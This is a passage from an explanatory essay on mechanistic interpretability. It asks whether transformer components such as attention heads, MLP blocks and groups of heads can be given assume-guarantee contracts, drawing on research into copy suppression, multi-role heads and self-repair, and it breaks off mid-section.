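# Which Parts of a Neural Network Can Be Given Stable Specifications

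## Component contracts and the parts of a transformer

A component specification describes what one part of a system does, precisely enough that an engineer can reason about the whole system without re-examining that part. Programmers write specifications for functions, and control engineers write them for the subsystems of cars and aircraft. The parts of a trained neural network have no such specifications. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the weights) until the network as a whole performs well, and no designer decides what any single part is for. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies those parts after training, has produced many descriptions of what a part appears to do on the inputs that researchers examined, but a specification must also hold for other inputs.

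We want specifications mainly because every test set is finite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists safety guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs among the purposes for which researchers most need to look inside a model. When large software has such guarantees, they come largely from specifications of its parts. It is an open question which parts of a network could be given specifications, and over what range of circumstances those specifications would stay true. The question is easiest to approach through software, where people first worked out the idea.

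### What a contract is

A component contract is usually an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (A, G). A is an assumption about the component's inputs and surroundings, and G is a guarantee about what the component delivers when A holds. *VERDICT* (2026), a paper on verifying C programs, gives the example of a function named swap, which exchanges two entries of an array and has a contract with three clauses.

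- Assumption: both memory locations are valid and writable.
- Guarantee: the two values end up exchanged.
- Guarantee: no other location changes. (Verification engineers call this a frame condition.)

A proof tool checks the body of swap against this contract once. Another function, reverse, calls swap in a loop to reverse an array. When the tool verifies reverse, it checks at the call to swap that both locations are writable, then assumes the exchange and the frame condition without rechecking swap's code.

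Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give the exact definition. Take the set of all conceivable behaviours, where a behaviour is one full record of the values that every variable takes. A component is a set of behaviours, namely those it can display, and A and G are sets of behaviours too. An environment is any component that meets A. A component M satisfies the contract if M, running together with any such environment, displays only behaviours in G. Running together amounts to intersecting the sets, so the condition boils down to this:

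M ∩ A ⊆ G

When A fails, the contract implies nothing about M. If a caller passes swap an invalid location, the function may do anything and still satisfy its contract. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) warns that when an assumption can never hold, every component passes the check, so the check tests nothing. The paper also explains that without a frame condition, the proof tool must treat every location the function could reach as possibly changed, which leaves too little information to prove much about the calling code.

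### How contracts compose, and why that scales

Contracts compose when one component's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the example of a car that must stop at red lights. A neural network classifies the camera image, and the brakes act on the resulting class. The network's contract assumes that the image lies in a region of inputs where a solver has proved the label constant, and guarantees that label. The contract for the brakes and vehicle assumes that the class is red and guarantees that the speed falls to zero within 3 seconds. Together, the contracts imply that the car stops within 3 seconds if the image lies in a region whose label is red, without anyone having to analyse the camera images, network and brakes as a single system.

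Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) prove a general rule in *Pacti*, a paper on a software tool that computes with contracts. Suppose a component with contract (a, g) feeds a component with contract (a′, g′). If a and g together imply a′, then the two components jointly satisfy a contract whose assumption is a alone and whose guarantee is anything that follows from g and g′ together. If a and g cover only part of a′, the rest is added to the pair's assumption, and the surroundings must satisfy it.

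The exact composite, before anyone simplifies it, is less tidy. Once each G includes everything outside its own A (which changes nothing about who satisfies the contract), the composite of (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) is:

- guarantee: G₁ ∩ G₂
- assumption: (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The term after the union sign is harmless because behaviours outside G₁ ∩ G₂ cannot occur while both components satisfy their contracts. The formula extends to any finite number of components, and the result is the strongest contract that a system satisfies when each component satisfies its own (*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, 2026). But the formulas grow with each composition. The Pacti tool keeps them readable by rewriting each result in terms of the combined system's inputs and outputs and discarding the internal variables, which usually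 weakens the contract.

A transformer computes from input to output, so later parts can depend on earlier ones but never the reverse. This avoids a complication from engineering, where two components can each rely on the other's guarantee. Păsăreanu and colleagues' simple rule does not apply in that case, and a proof needs an inductive argument to avoid circularity.

Checking components separately leaves far fewer states to check. Three components with 1,000 internal states each have up to a billion joint states, compared with 3,000 across three separate checks. *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking* (Berezin, Campos and Clarke, 1998) notes that combining parallel processes often causes this explosion. *ConVer* (2026) applies the standard remedy to C programs. It checks the whole program's property using a contract in place of every function call, then checks each function's code in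 isolation against its own contract.

Contracts do not always save time, though. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) compares checking with and without contracts as the number of calls to a function grows. Direct checking goes through the function's body again at every call, so it takes longer with each added call until it times out. With a contract, nearly all the time goes into proving once that the function meets it. Checking the calling code afterwards took about 3 milliseconds in one benchmark. When that benchmark had only a single call, using a contract took two to five times as long as direct checking.

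A contract also has to be compact. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) requires a specification to be strong enough that callers can check their own obligations, and small enough that they don't have to examine the whole tree of functions underneath. Parts of a language model run at every position of every prompt, so they are reused constantly, but compactness looks harder to achieve.

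### The parts of a transformer

Păsăreanu and colleagues also give an example of a contract for a network treated as a single block. For a network that gives drones turning advice, they proved that every input within distance 0.28 of a certain point yields the advice "clear of conflict". They proved 177 regions safe in all, 125 against every wrong label and 52 against particular wrong labels. None of this required an account of what happens inside the network, but writing contracts for its parts requires knowing what those parts are.

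A language model takes in a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score called a logit for every token that could come next. The dominant architecture is the transformer. At each token position it carries a running vector of d numbers, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module and an MLP block, and both add to that vector:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

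h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers share and that does no processing of its own. Because components only add to the stream, its final vector is the sum of the input embedding (the vector that encodes the token itself) and everything the components added.

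An attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result at the current position. Heads thus move information between positions. An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the neurons.

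By contrast, swap has a frame condition that confines its changes to two memory locations, so other code can ignore it. A head has something like a frame, because its output lies in a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Two heads can in principle write to disjoint subspaces and never interact, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. Every later component can read whatever directions its weights pick out, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier components wrote by reading it and adding its negative.

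The frame gets even weaker if the model packs its information tightly. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated topics, so instead of treating single neurons as units, researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activation vectors that each stand for one property. The superposition hypothesis holds that a model represents more features than the space has dimensions. Their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so the model uses directions that nearly are.

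*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks that had to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it, for example 20 features in 5 dimensions. When all features were active most of the time, the network kept the 5 most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it also stored extra ones along overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others, but this seldom matters when features are rare. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that neurons with several meanings can arise even when there are no more features than neurons.

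Interference between features can make a component's contract depend on which other features are active. Suppose five feature directions lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and each feature takes values from 0 to 1. A component reads a feature by projecting onto its direction, subtracting 0.4 and setting negative results to zero. When the feature is absent and one neighbouring feature is fully active, the projection is 0.31 and the component correctly reads zero. When both neighbours are fully active, the projection is 0.62 and the component reads 0.22 instead of zero. The guarantee "reads zero when the feature is absent" therefore holds under the assumption that at most one other feature is active, but not in general.

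### Ablation and patching

Researchers use two kinds of experiment to find out what a unit contributes, where a unit is whichever part they have chosen to describe, whether a head, a feature, or something larger. In an ablation, they remove the unit's output by replacing it with zeros or an average. In patching, they replace an activation with one from a run on another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the procedure. The model runs as usual up to the unit, researchers overwrite the unit's output, and every later component computes from the altered value. They can also overwrite the output only where a particular later component receives it.

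Researchers use "ablation" loosely, so two people who report "we ablated this head" may have done rather different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as one type of ablation, and lists six choices behind any such experiment, including the type of component, the replacement value and the token positions.

Later components respond to the altered value, so the change in the answer combines the unit's own contribution with their response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates the two with terms from causal inference. The direct effect is the change when the altered output reaches only the final logits and everything else stays as it was. The total effect is the change when the alteration also spreads through all later components. One can measure a head's direct effect by subtracting its output from the residual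 stream at the end of the model and adding the replacement, as in *Successor Heads* (2023), which studies heads that map Monday to Tuesday or one to two. McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but found that the two measures disagree in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Three statements about one unit

Claims about "what a head does" tend to run three different statements together:

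- the computed function, which is the exact map from what the unit receives to what it outputs;
- the behaviour summary, a short description of what the unit does on the inputs that actually reach it, such as "this head copies the name that came up earlier";
- the effect on the answer, meaning how much the model's output changes because of what the unit wrote.

A head's weights completely determine the function it computes. A different prompt changes the vectors that reach the head, but the same vectors always produce the same output, whatever the rest of the network does. The function is therefore stable unless someone retrains the model, and it is a valid contract that holds for any input. But it is long. With a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and heads of width 128, the four matrices of a single head hold about 2.1 million numbers, and usually nobody knows a shorter way to write the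 function down. Using it as the specification would hide none of the implementation, much like pasting the body of swap into every caller.

A behaviour summary is short because it covers only the inputs that reached the unit in the contexts somebody examined. It approximates the unit's function on those inputs. A new kind of prompt, or a change in what an earlier component writes, changes the inputs the unit receives, and the summary may then be false even though the function is the same.

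A unit's effect on the answer also depends on everything downstream, so it can change even when the unit's inputs and outputs stay the same. This is true even of a unit whose output goes straight to the logits. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final vector by a measure of its size, so a fixed contribution affects them less when other components make that vector larger. McGrath and colleagues hold the divisor at its original value when they compute direct effects, which keeps the contributions of different layers additive. This convention is sensible for measurement, but a contract could not simply adopt it, because the divisor changes in the running model.

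### Two heads that cover for each other

A hypothetical example with two heads shows how the three statements differ. It covers only prompts in which a name repeats. Head A adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. Head B comes later and adds 0.8 × max(0, 3 − a), where a is head A's contribution. Removing a head means setting its output to zero.

| | Head A writes | Head B writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
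| Both heads in place | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Head A removed | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Head B removed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Head A's direct effect on the total is 3, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.6 because head B responds to the removal. One can isolate that response by altering what head A sends to one receiver at a time. If only the answer loses head A's 3, while head B still receives it, the total falls from 3 to 0. If only head B loses it, head B writes 2.4 on top of the 3 and the total rises to 5.4. The loss of 3 and the gain of 2.4 make the net loss of 0.6, which correctly measures the effect of removing head A but is much smaller than its direct effect.

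Head B's computed function, the formula with the 0.8, is true whenever head B runs, and in this contrived case it is also short. The summary "head B writes nothing here" is true in the intact model but false once head A is removed. Removing head B has no effect while head A is present but lowers the output by 2.4 when head A is absent. The summary of head A, "writes 3 when a name repeats", holds whenever head A runs, but removing head A lowers the output by 0.6 or 3, depending on whether head B is present.

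Head B applies the same formula before and after the ablation, and only its input changes, so it is not a backup that switches on when another part fails. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much apparent self-repair in real language models also comes from a fixed coefficient that was already active in the intact network.

Head B also shows that a dispensable component can still be useful. The intact model does not need it, but when head A is removed, head B supplies 2.4 by itself. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified single-block model. In that model, whether patching a unit in is enough to produce an answer and whether ablating the unit destroys that answer depend on generally unrelated quantities, and neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

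A contract makes the failed summary true again by stating its assumption: if a is at least 3, head B writes 0. Head A's contract guarantees a = 3 on these prompts, which satisfies that assumption, so the two contracts compose and give a total of 3. If head A is removed, head B's contract remains true, but its assumption is no longer guaranteed, so we can't use the contract to conclude that head B writes 0.

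The pair can have its own contract, which guarantees a total of at least 2.4 if at most one head is removed. The proof uses only what each head guarantees. If head B runs, a is either 3 or 0, and the total is 3 or 2.4. If head B does not run, head A does, and the total is 3. This contract is weaker than "the total is 3", but holds in three rows of the table instead of two.

Even in this example, the guarantee of 2.4 holds only if "removing" head A means replacing its output with zero or another value that isn't negative. For any output a between 0 and 3, the total is 2.4 + 0.2a, so replacing the output with 1.5, as an average might, lowers the total by 0.3 and the guarantee still holds. Replacing it with −5, for example by patching in a value from an unusual prompt, brings the total down to 1.4, which is below the guarantee.

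### Four questions for every unit

Contracts for the same component can differ greatly in usefulness. Incer and colleagues, in their algebra of contracts, order them by refinement, where one contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. This ordering leaves many pairs unranked, including the two contracts for the total above, because one assumes less and the other guarantees more. (Their algebra also has a conjunction operation, which joins several contracts about one component.) Four questions help compare the usefulness of contracts for a unit in a transformer.

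Contracts differ in how broad their assumptions are. "Head B writes nothing if a is at least 3" covers the intact model on prompts with a repeated name, while the formula for head B covers any value of a. If a contract's assumption never holds, every unit trivially satisfies the contract.

The guarantee "Head B writes some number that is zero or more" is true for every a, but a reader learns almost nothing about the answer from it. Broad assumptions tend to make guarantees less informative, because a guarantee that must hold in more contexts can usually rule out less in each.

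A contract can be correct and still cover little of a unit's behaviour. The contract for head A concerns repeated names, but a real head might be active mostly on punctuation or program code, and the contract would then leave most of what the head writes unexplained. A broad assumption does not guarantee coverage either, because a contract that holds on every prompt may still constrain only one of the many directions in which the unit writes.

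The contracts compose only if each unit's guarantee implies what the next unit assumes, allowing for everything else that adds to the same residual stream. If a later component needs at least 2 from the pair to work properly, the pair's contract is sufficient, even with a head missing. If the component needs 2.5, the contract is not sufficient, although the intact network supplies 3 on every one of these prompts.

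## Single attention heads and MLP blocks

Attention heads and MLP blocks are the obvious units to try first because the architecture already defines them. Anyone with a copy of a model can list them without training a dictionary of features, and everyone will get the same list. Each unit also has exact inputs and outputs. GPT-2 Small, a much-studied OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. If each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks had a short contract, those 156 contracts would describe nearly the whole model.

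A head's contract has to cover both where the head attends and what it writes when it attends there, so it would look something like this:

- Assumption: the residual stream holds certain information at the current position and at earlier ones.
- Guarantee: the head attends mostly to positions of a stated kind.
- Guarantee: it writes a stated kind of vector.
- Guarantee: it writes nothing else that matters.

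The last clause is the head's version of a frame condition.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to describe the main thing that one head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), does across all ordinary text. Given the text "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head's contract is that if earlier components strongly predict a token that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit.

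The weights support both halves of this. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers computed what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", which a contract could exclude. The researchers also computed where the head would attend if the model were predicting a single token, and in 95.7% of cases it attended to that token more than to any other. These calculations use idealised inputs, but the result about writing carries over fairly well to real text, where tokens that received more than 10% of the head's attention were among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

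To measure how much of the head's behaviour the description covers, McDougall and colleagues stripped out everything else. At each position, they kept only what the head moved from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and of that only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages. Then they compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The score is:

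share explained = 1 − (divergence with the stripped-down head) / (divergence with the head's direct output averaged away)

On OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that imitates GPT-2's training data, the score was 76.9%. On the 1% of tokens where the head matters most, it was 88.1%. That is impressive for a description that fits in a sentence. It also explains an older puzzle, since researchers working on a narrow task with names had seen this head push against the right answer, and copy suppression predicts that it would. (It contributes to self-repair too.)

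But the test is lenient. It keeps the head's real attention weights for the surviving tokens, so the description never has to predict how strongly the head acts. The same procedure also preserves more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although L10H7 scores highest. Other measures give rather different numbers:

| What the test keeps | What it measures | Share recovered |
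|---|---|---|
| Suppression of strongly predicted tokens | Change in output probabilities | 76.9% |
| Suppression of strongly predicted tokens | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Suppression of strongly predicted tokens | Size of the change in loss, token by token | 45% |
| Attention rebuilt from predicted tokens | Change in output probabilities | 25% |
| Attention rebuilt with related words and fitted corrections | Change in output probabilities | 61% |

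Loss is the penalty a model incurs for giving the right next token a low probability. The 82% and the 45% differ because L10H7 makes the loss worse on almost as many tokens as it improves, and these effects cancel in an average. A description can therefore match the average while being wrong about individual cases. A contract is a claim about individual cases, so the 45% is more relevant here. The researchers think this figure is low mainly because the head is not very useful on many tokens. On the 1% of tokens with the most extreme changes in loss, the description recovers 73.3%.

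The bottom two rows come from a harder test. The researchers recalculated the head's attention using only which tokens were in the text and how strongly the model was predicting each of them. This recovered 25%. They reached 61% by letting a prediction of "prison" count towards attention to "prisons", and by fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so that's about 100,000 fitted numbers. The head has only about 197,000 weights, so the more accurate description is about half as long as the exact function it was meant to summarise.

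It is unclear whether the remaining gap reflects other functions of the head or just more copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues conclude from the 61% that the head has other important functions. But they also found that in 39 of the 57 worst failures among 6,000 cases, the intact head was attending most to a capitalised word. This suggests that the head was suppressing names and that the rebuilt attention did not capture this.

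### Heads with several jobs

L10H7 may also be an unusually easy head. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small do at least two different tasks. A sparse autoencoder is a model that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers trained one for each layer, on the combined output of the layer's 12 heads. Each feature consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the relative size of a head's slice roughly indicates how much of the feature that head writes. For every head, one of the researchers took the ten features in which that head's slice was relatively largest and judged whether they were related, mainly by reading texts in which they were active.

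All ten features were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, four had features of exactly two kinds, and the remaining 118 were more mixed. The 90% therefore includes heads where only one feature out of ten didn't fit. If we count those eight heads as having one job, the figure drops to 85%.

Kissane and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound, because a head with several jobs can look uniform if one job dominates its top ten features. Some heads may also be wrongly counted as mixed. The top ten features of L5H10 all responded to the topic of the text, though to different topics, and the annotator counted the head as mixed, but "tracks the topic" would have been a reasonable single description. Kissane and colleagues also warn that an autoencoder can learn misleading features, and that their method misses whatever several heads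 write jointly. The percentage depends a lot on how finely one divides up tasks, but only very broad task definitions would give most heads a single task.

At least one case doesn't depend on the autoencoder. L10H2 appeared to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to predict the random-looking base64 characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/". The researchers built a set of test prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing L10H2 hurt performance the most on both tasks, so a specification that covered only digit copying would omit the head's role in predicting web addresses.

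*Successor Heads* measured how one head divides its work. L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, is the head that maps Monday to Tuesday. The researchers sampled 128 passages from the model's training data, found the tokens on which the head reduced the loss, and compared the right answer with the tokens the head was attending to. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction. About a third came from three other behaviours:

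- completing acronyms, such as "OSD" when the head attends to "Defense";
- copying an earlier token;
- choosing some later item in a sequence, such as "third" after "first".

The remaining 28.7% fitted none of the four. The categories are loose, since "copying" covers any case where the right answer was among the five tokens that got the most attention.

If such a head is given a separate contract for each job, the contracts' assumptions can overlap. In the paper's example, the phrase "the First Limited Corporation" could lead to "Second" or to "FLC". Both assumptions hold, and neither contract determines how strongly the head promotes each answer.

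Narrowing a contract's assumption is sometimes enough to fix it. L5H1 and L5H5 in GPT-2 Small are both induction heads: when a token repeats, they attend to the token that followed it last time. Kissane and colleagues found that L5H5 does this after a single matching token, whereas L5H1 mostly needs two or more. They took real examples with longer matches and changed one word so that only one token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still averaged 0.43. A contract that calls L5H1 an induction head is therefore wrong for single-token matches, but adding the condition "if at least two tokens match" largely repairs it.

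In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) see the fact that one head can have several roles as a basic limit on naming heads by function. They instead describe a head by the singular vectors of its weight matrices, which are pairs of input and output directions along which a matrix acts independently. Information moves between two tokens only if both line up with the right directions. A specification based on this description would have one clause per direction instead of one per role.

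### What a head does on average

Copy suppression took a whole paper for one head. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, have a recipe that produces a description of any head automatically. Two averages over a large body of text go into it:

- W(s, t), the attention that a token of type s pays to a token of type t when t is present (a type is an entry in the vocabulary, such as "Paris");
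- μ(t), the vector that the head moves from tokens of type t.

For a new text, they rescale the attention averages so that they add up to one over the types present, and then combine the vectors:

Â(s, t) = W(s, t) / Σ W(s, t′)

predicted output = Σ Â(s, t) × μ(t)

Suppose attention from "in" averages 0.3 to "the" and 0.1 to "Paris", and those are the only two tokens it can attend to in a text. The predicted weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, regardless of word order. The full method also handles repeated tokens.

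The head's output can deviate from this prediction because its attention weights are unusual, say 0.2 on "the" and 0.8 on "Paris". It can also deviate because the attended token carries unusual content, for instance if earlier layers have marked this "Paris" as the Trojan prince. The two contributions add up exactly to the total difference. Adler and colleagues measure the deviation as one minus the cosine similarity between the actual and predicted outputs, so 0 means the outputs point in the same direction and 1 means they are at right angles.

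Anyone can compute the average without judging what the head is for, which is an advantage in a candidate contract, but it is long. The researchers tracked the 1,000 most frequent types, which make up about two thirds of the text. For one head of GPT-2 Small, that requires a million attention averages and 1,000 vectors of 768 numbers, roughly nine times as many numbers as the head's weights.

It also cannot stand in for the heads in a trained model. When Adler and colleagues replaced the output of every head in GPT-2 Small with its predicted output, the loss on ordinary web text rose by 2.36, so the probability of the right token typically fell to about a tenth. On prompts with a repeated sequence, where the model has to look back to find the answer, the loss rose by 9.19, and the probability typically fell by a factor of nearly ten thousand. In three Pythia models with between 160 million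 and 12 billion parameters, the same replacement barely raised the loss for the first hundred or so training steps. The increase in loss grew around the time the models formed induction heads.

Averaged outputs are more useful for comparing heads. Adler and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by averaging each head's actual and predicted outputs over many texts and comparing the two averages. The best-predicted heads include duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token and deviate from the prediction by as little as 0.001. Four previous-token heads, which attend one position back, deviate by 0.05 to 0.10. The worst-predicted heads include five that write information about position (0.34 to 0.41), three induction heads (0.25 to 0.29) and several that copy names. The researchers suggest that the well-predicted heads apply one local rule at every position,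 while the others retrieve something specific to the text.

A head can have a low deviation in this ranking even when the prediction is badly wrong on each text, because the errors cancel in the average over many texts. For example, a previous-token head puts its attention on one position, whereas the prediction spreads it over all the tokens present.

For such a head, "attends to the previous token" is a shorter and more accurate description than a table of averages, but it is still loose. On repeated random sequences, the four heads gave the previous token only 18% to 33% of their attention, although Adler and colleagues write that these heads always attend one position back.

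Conversely, a head can deviate a lot and still follow a simple rule. L1H3 has the third-highest deviation, yet a smooth function of the current position explains 99.6% of the variance in the attention it pays to the start of the text. That rule would make an excellent guarantee, but only for part of what the head writes, because attention to the start accounts for 36% of the variation in the head's output for a given type of token.

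### Predictable heads that carry task information

An average over ordinary text gives almost no weight to rare kinds of prompt. If a head's output matches the prediction on 999 texts and is at right angles to it on one more, the average deviation is 0.001. Induction heads behave much like this. When Adler and colleagues measured deviations text by text on ordinary writing, the strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 208 heads, deviated less than nearly all the others. When they gave GPT-2 Small passages that repeat themselves, the deviations of four induction heads rose by 0.48 to 0.64, more than those of any other heads.

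They also looked at prompts that teach a task by example, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:". For each head, they averaged the output at the final colon over many such prompts and subtracted the output expected at a colon in ordinary text. Following a 2024 method by Todd and others, they took the ten heads with the largest differences and added those differences while the model processed a prompt without examples. If the differences carry the task, the model should then perform it. Gemma-2-2B gave the correct past tense for 93% of new words and the correct antonym for 76%, but the correct capital city for only 1%.

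Four of the heads that ranked in the top ten for at least one of these tasks are also among Gemma's fifteen best-predicted heads on ordinary text. The evidence is weaker for one of these, L6H0, because it ranked in the top ten on the capital-cities task, where adding the vectors hardly worked. In GPT-2 Small, the corresponding heads are fairly well predicted but are not among the fifteen best predicted.

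Suppose someone had checked one of the other three heads on millions of words of web text and written the contract "at a colon, this head writes roughly its usual vector". The check would have succeeded, but the contract would have failed on a prompt with a few worked examples, which is a very common way to use a language model. Testing on more web text would hardly help. The contract's assumption has to exclude such prompts, or its guarantee has to cover them separately.

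### MLP blocks

An MLP block has a simpler interface than an attention head because it works on one position at a time. But the vector it receives already includes information that attention heads have moved from other positions, so context still affects its output. A model also has far fewer MLP blocks than heads, and each block handles every kind of text.

The first MLP block of GPT-2 Small comes closest to having a short specification. McDougall and colleagues treat its output as the model's effective embedding, a re-encoding of the current token that later heads read instead of the original embedding. When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after this block, the model's loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. "Re-encodes the current token" thus seems a decent summary of the block, although it leaves out some of what later components use. When the researchers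 stripped attention head L10H7's input at important earlier tokens down to the part that matches this re-encoding, the head's attention to those tokens typically dropped by 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

Summaries of a block's behavior by token get worse in later blocks. Adler and colleagues compared a block's average output over all occurrences of a token with its output for the token's average input. The two would agree if the variation between occurrences made little difference, or if the block responded to it linearly. In GPT-2's first block, the cosine similarity was 0.995. In layers 4 and 5 it was 0.65, and the typical error was slightly larger than the typical difference between tokens. In the residual stream, cosine similarity falls by only about 0.02 to 0.03 per layer, because the stream also contains the outputs of other components. This smaller error is reassuring for predicting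 averages, but it doesn't help much with specifying the block itself.

Such a summary can fail abruptly, as it did in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Adler and colleagues fed the model's second MLP block an input that was slightly wrong because they had predicted it from averages. The layer magnified the error 17 times, with nearly all of the growth in the MLP block. When they shrank the same error, it grew only 1.6 times. Around 25 of the block's 8,192 gates, which control how much each internal unit contributes, produced almost 95% of the excess. A contract stating that small input errors stay small would be true within a certain region and badly false just outside it, so the assumption would have to specify the region's boundary. The other four models they tested had no comparable jump, so even a well-tested contract for this kind of block might not hold for another model.

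### What a head's contract can promise

The safest specifications for a head describe what it writes once it attends somewhere. For L10H7, the specification could be that if the head attends to a position that holds essentially one token, and that token isn't on a list of exceptions, then the token will be among the ten it suppresses most. This follows from the weights, so anyone can check it by going through the vocabulary once, and it holds on every prompt that meets these conditions. The weak point is the assumption that a position holds essentially one token, because real positions also hold information about their surroundings.

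It is harder to specify where the head attends, and harder still to specify how strongly it acts. If the specification doesn't cover strength, it can't guarantee that the logit of "love" will fall by at least 1, which a later component may require.

A head's contract mainly lacks a guarantee that the head does nothing else. Listing more jobs does not provide that guarantee, because the head may have others that researchers have not found, and more than a quarter of the successor head's measured benefit fits none of the listed jobs. Outside the listed contexts, the contract guarantees only the constraint imposed by the architecture, which limits a GPT-2 Small head's output to a fixed subspace of at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

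## Groups of heads and whole layers

A group of heads may be easier to specify than any one head in it. When either of the two hypothetical heads was removed, the other compensated, so their joint specification still held. Some real heads behave similarly.

The best-known example is in GPT-2 Small. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Three heads called name movers copy that name to the output. Eight others, the backup name movers, contribute little until someone removes the first three. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin on such prompts, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

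### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied it in whole attention layers and named it the Hydra effect. They replaced one attention layer's output at a time, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, with the same layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP blocks that had been lowering the top answer's logit now lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

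The response was also quite regular. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model's training did not use dropout.

Single heads on ordinary text behave less regularly. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ran Pythia-1B on one million tokens of its training data and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define:

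self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, in this model and several others, but the amount varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the lost contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect on a token was almost useless for predicting the effect of removal there. A specification therefore can't treat the 70% from the Hydra experiments as a constant.

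Some of the repair happens even if no other head or MLP block responds. Removing a head usually shrinks the final vector, and the divisor for the logits shrinks with it, so the remaining contributions to the logits grow. If the right token has a logit of 15 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, the logit rises by about 0.3, which cancels the loss of a head that contributed 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

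On the task with two names, McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair comes from each head after the name movers. A head's share is the change in its direct contribution when the name movers are removed, divided by the sum of these changes over all later heads. The copy-suppression head L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, account for 39% of the repair. They normally lower the score of "Mary", and without the name movers they have less to suppress. The backup heads use a different mechanism.

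Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues think it does have one, the fixed coefficient mentioned earlier. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carry slightly more than half of the verdict. They then varied this signal by a "dose". A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. The contribution of a later neuron or direction roughly follows a line:

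contribution = own + γ × dose

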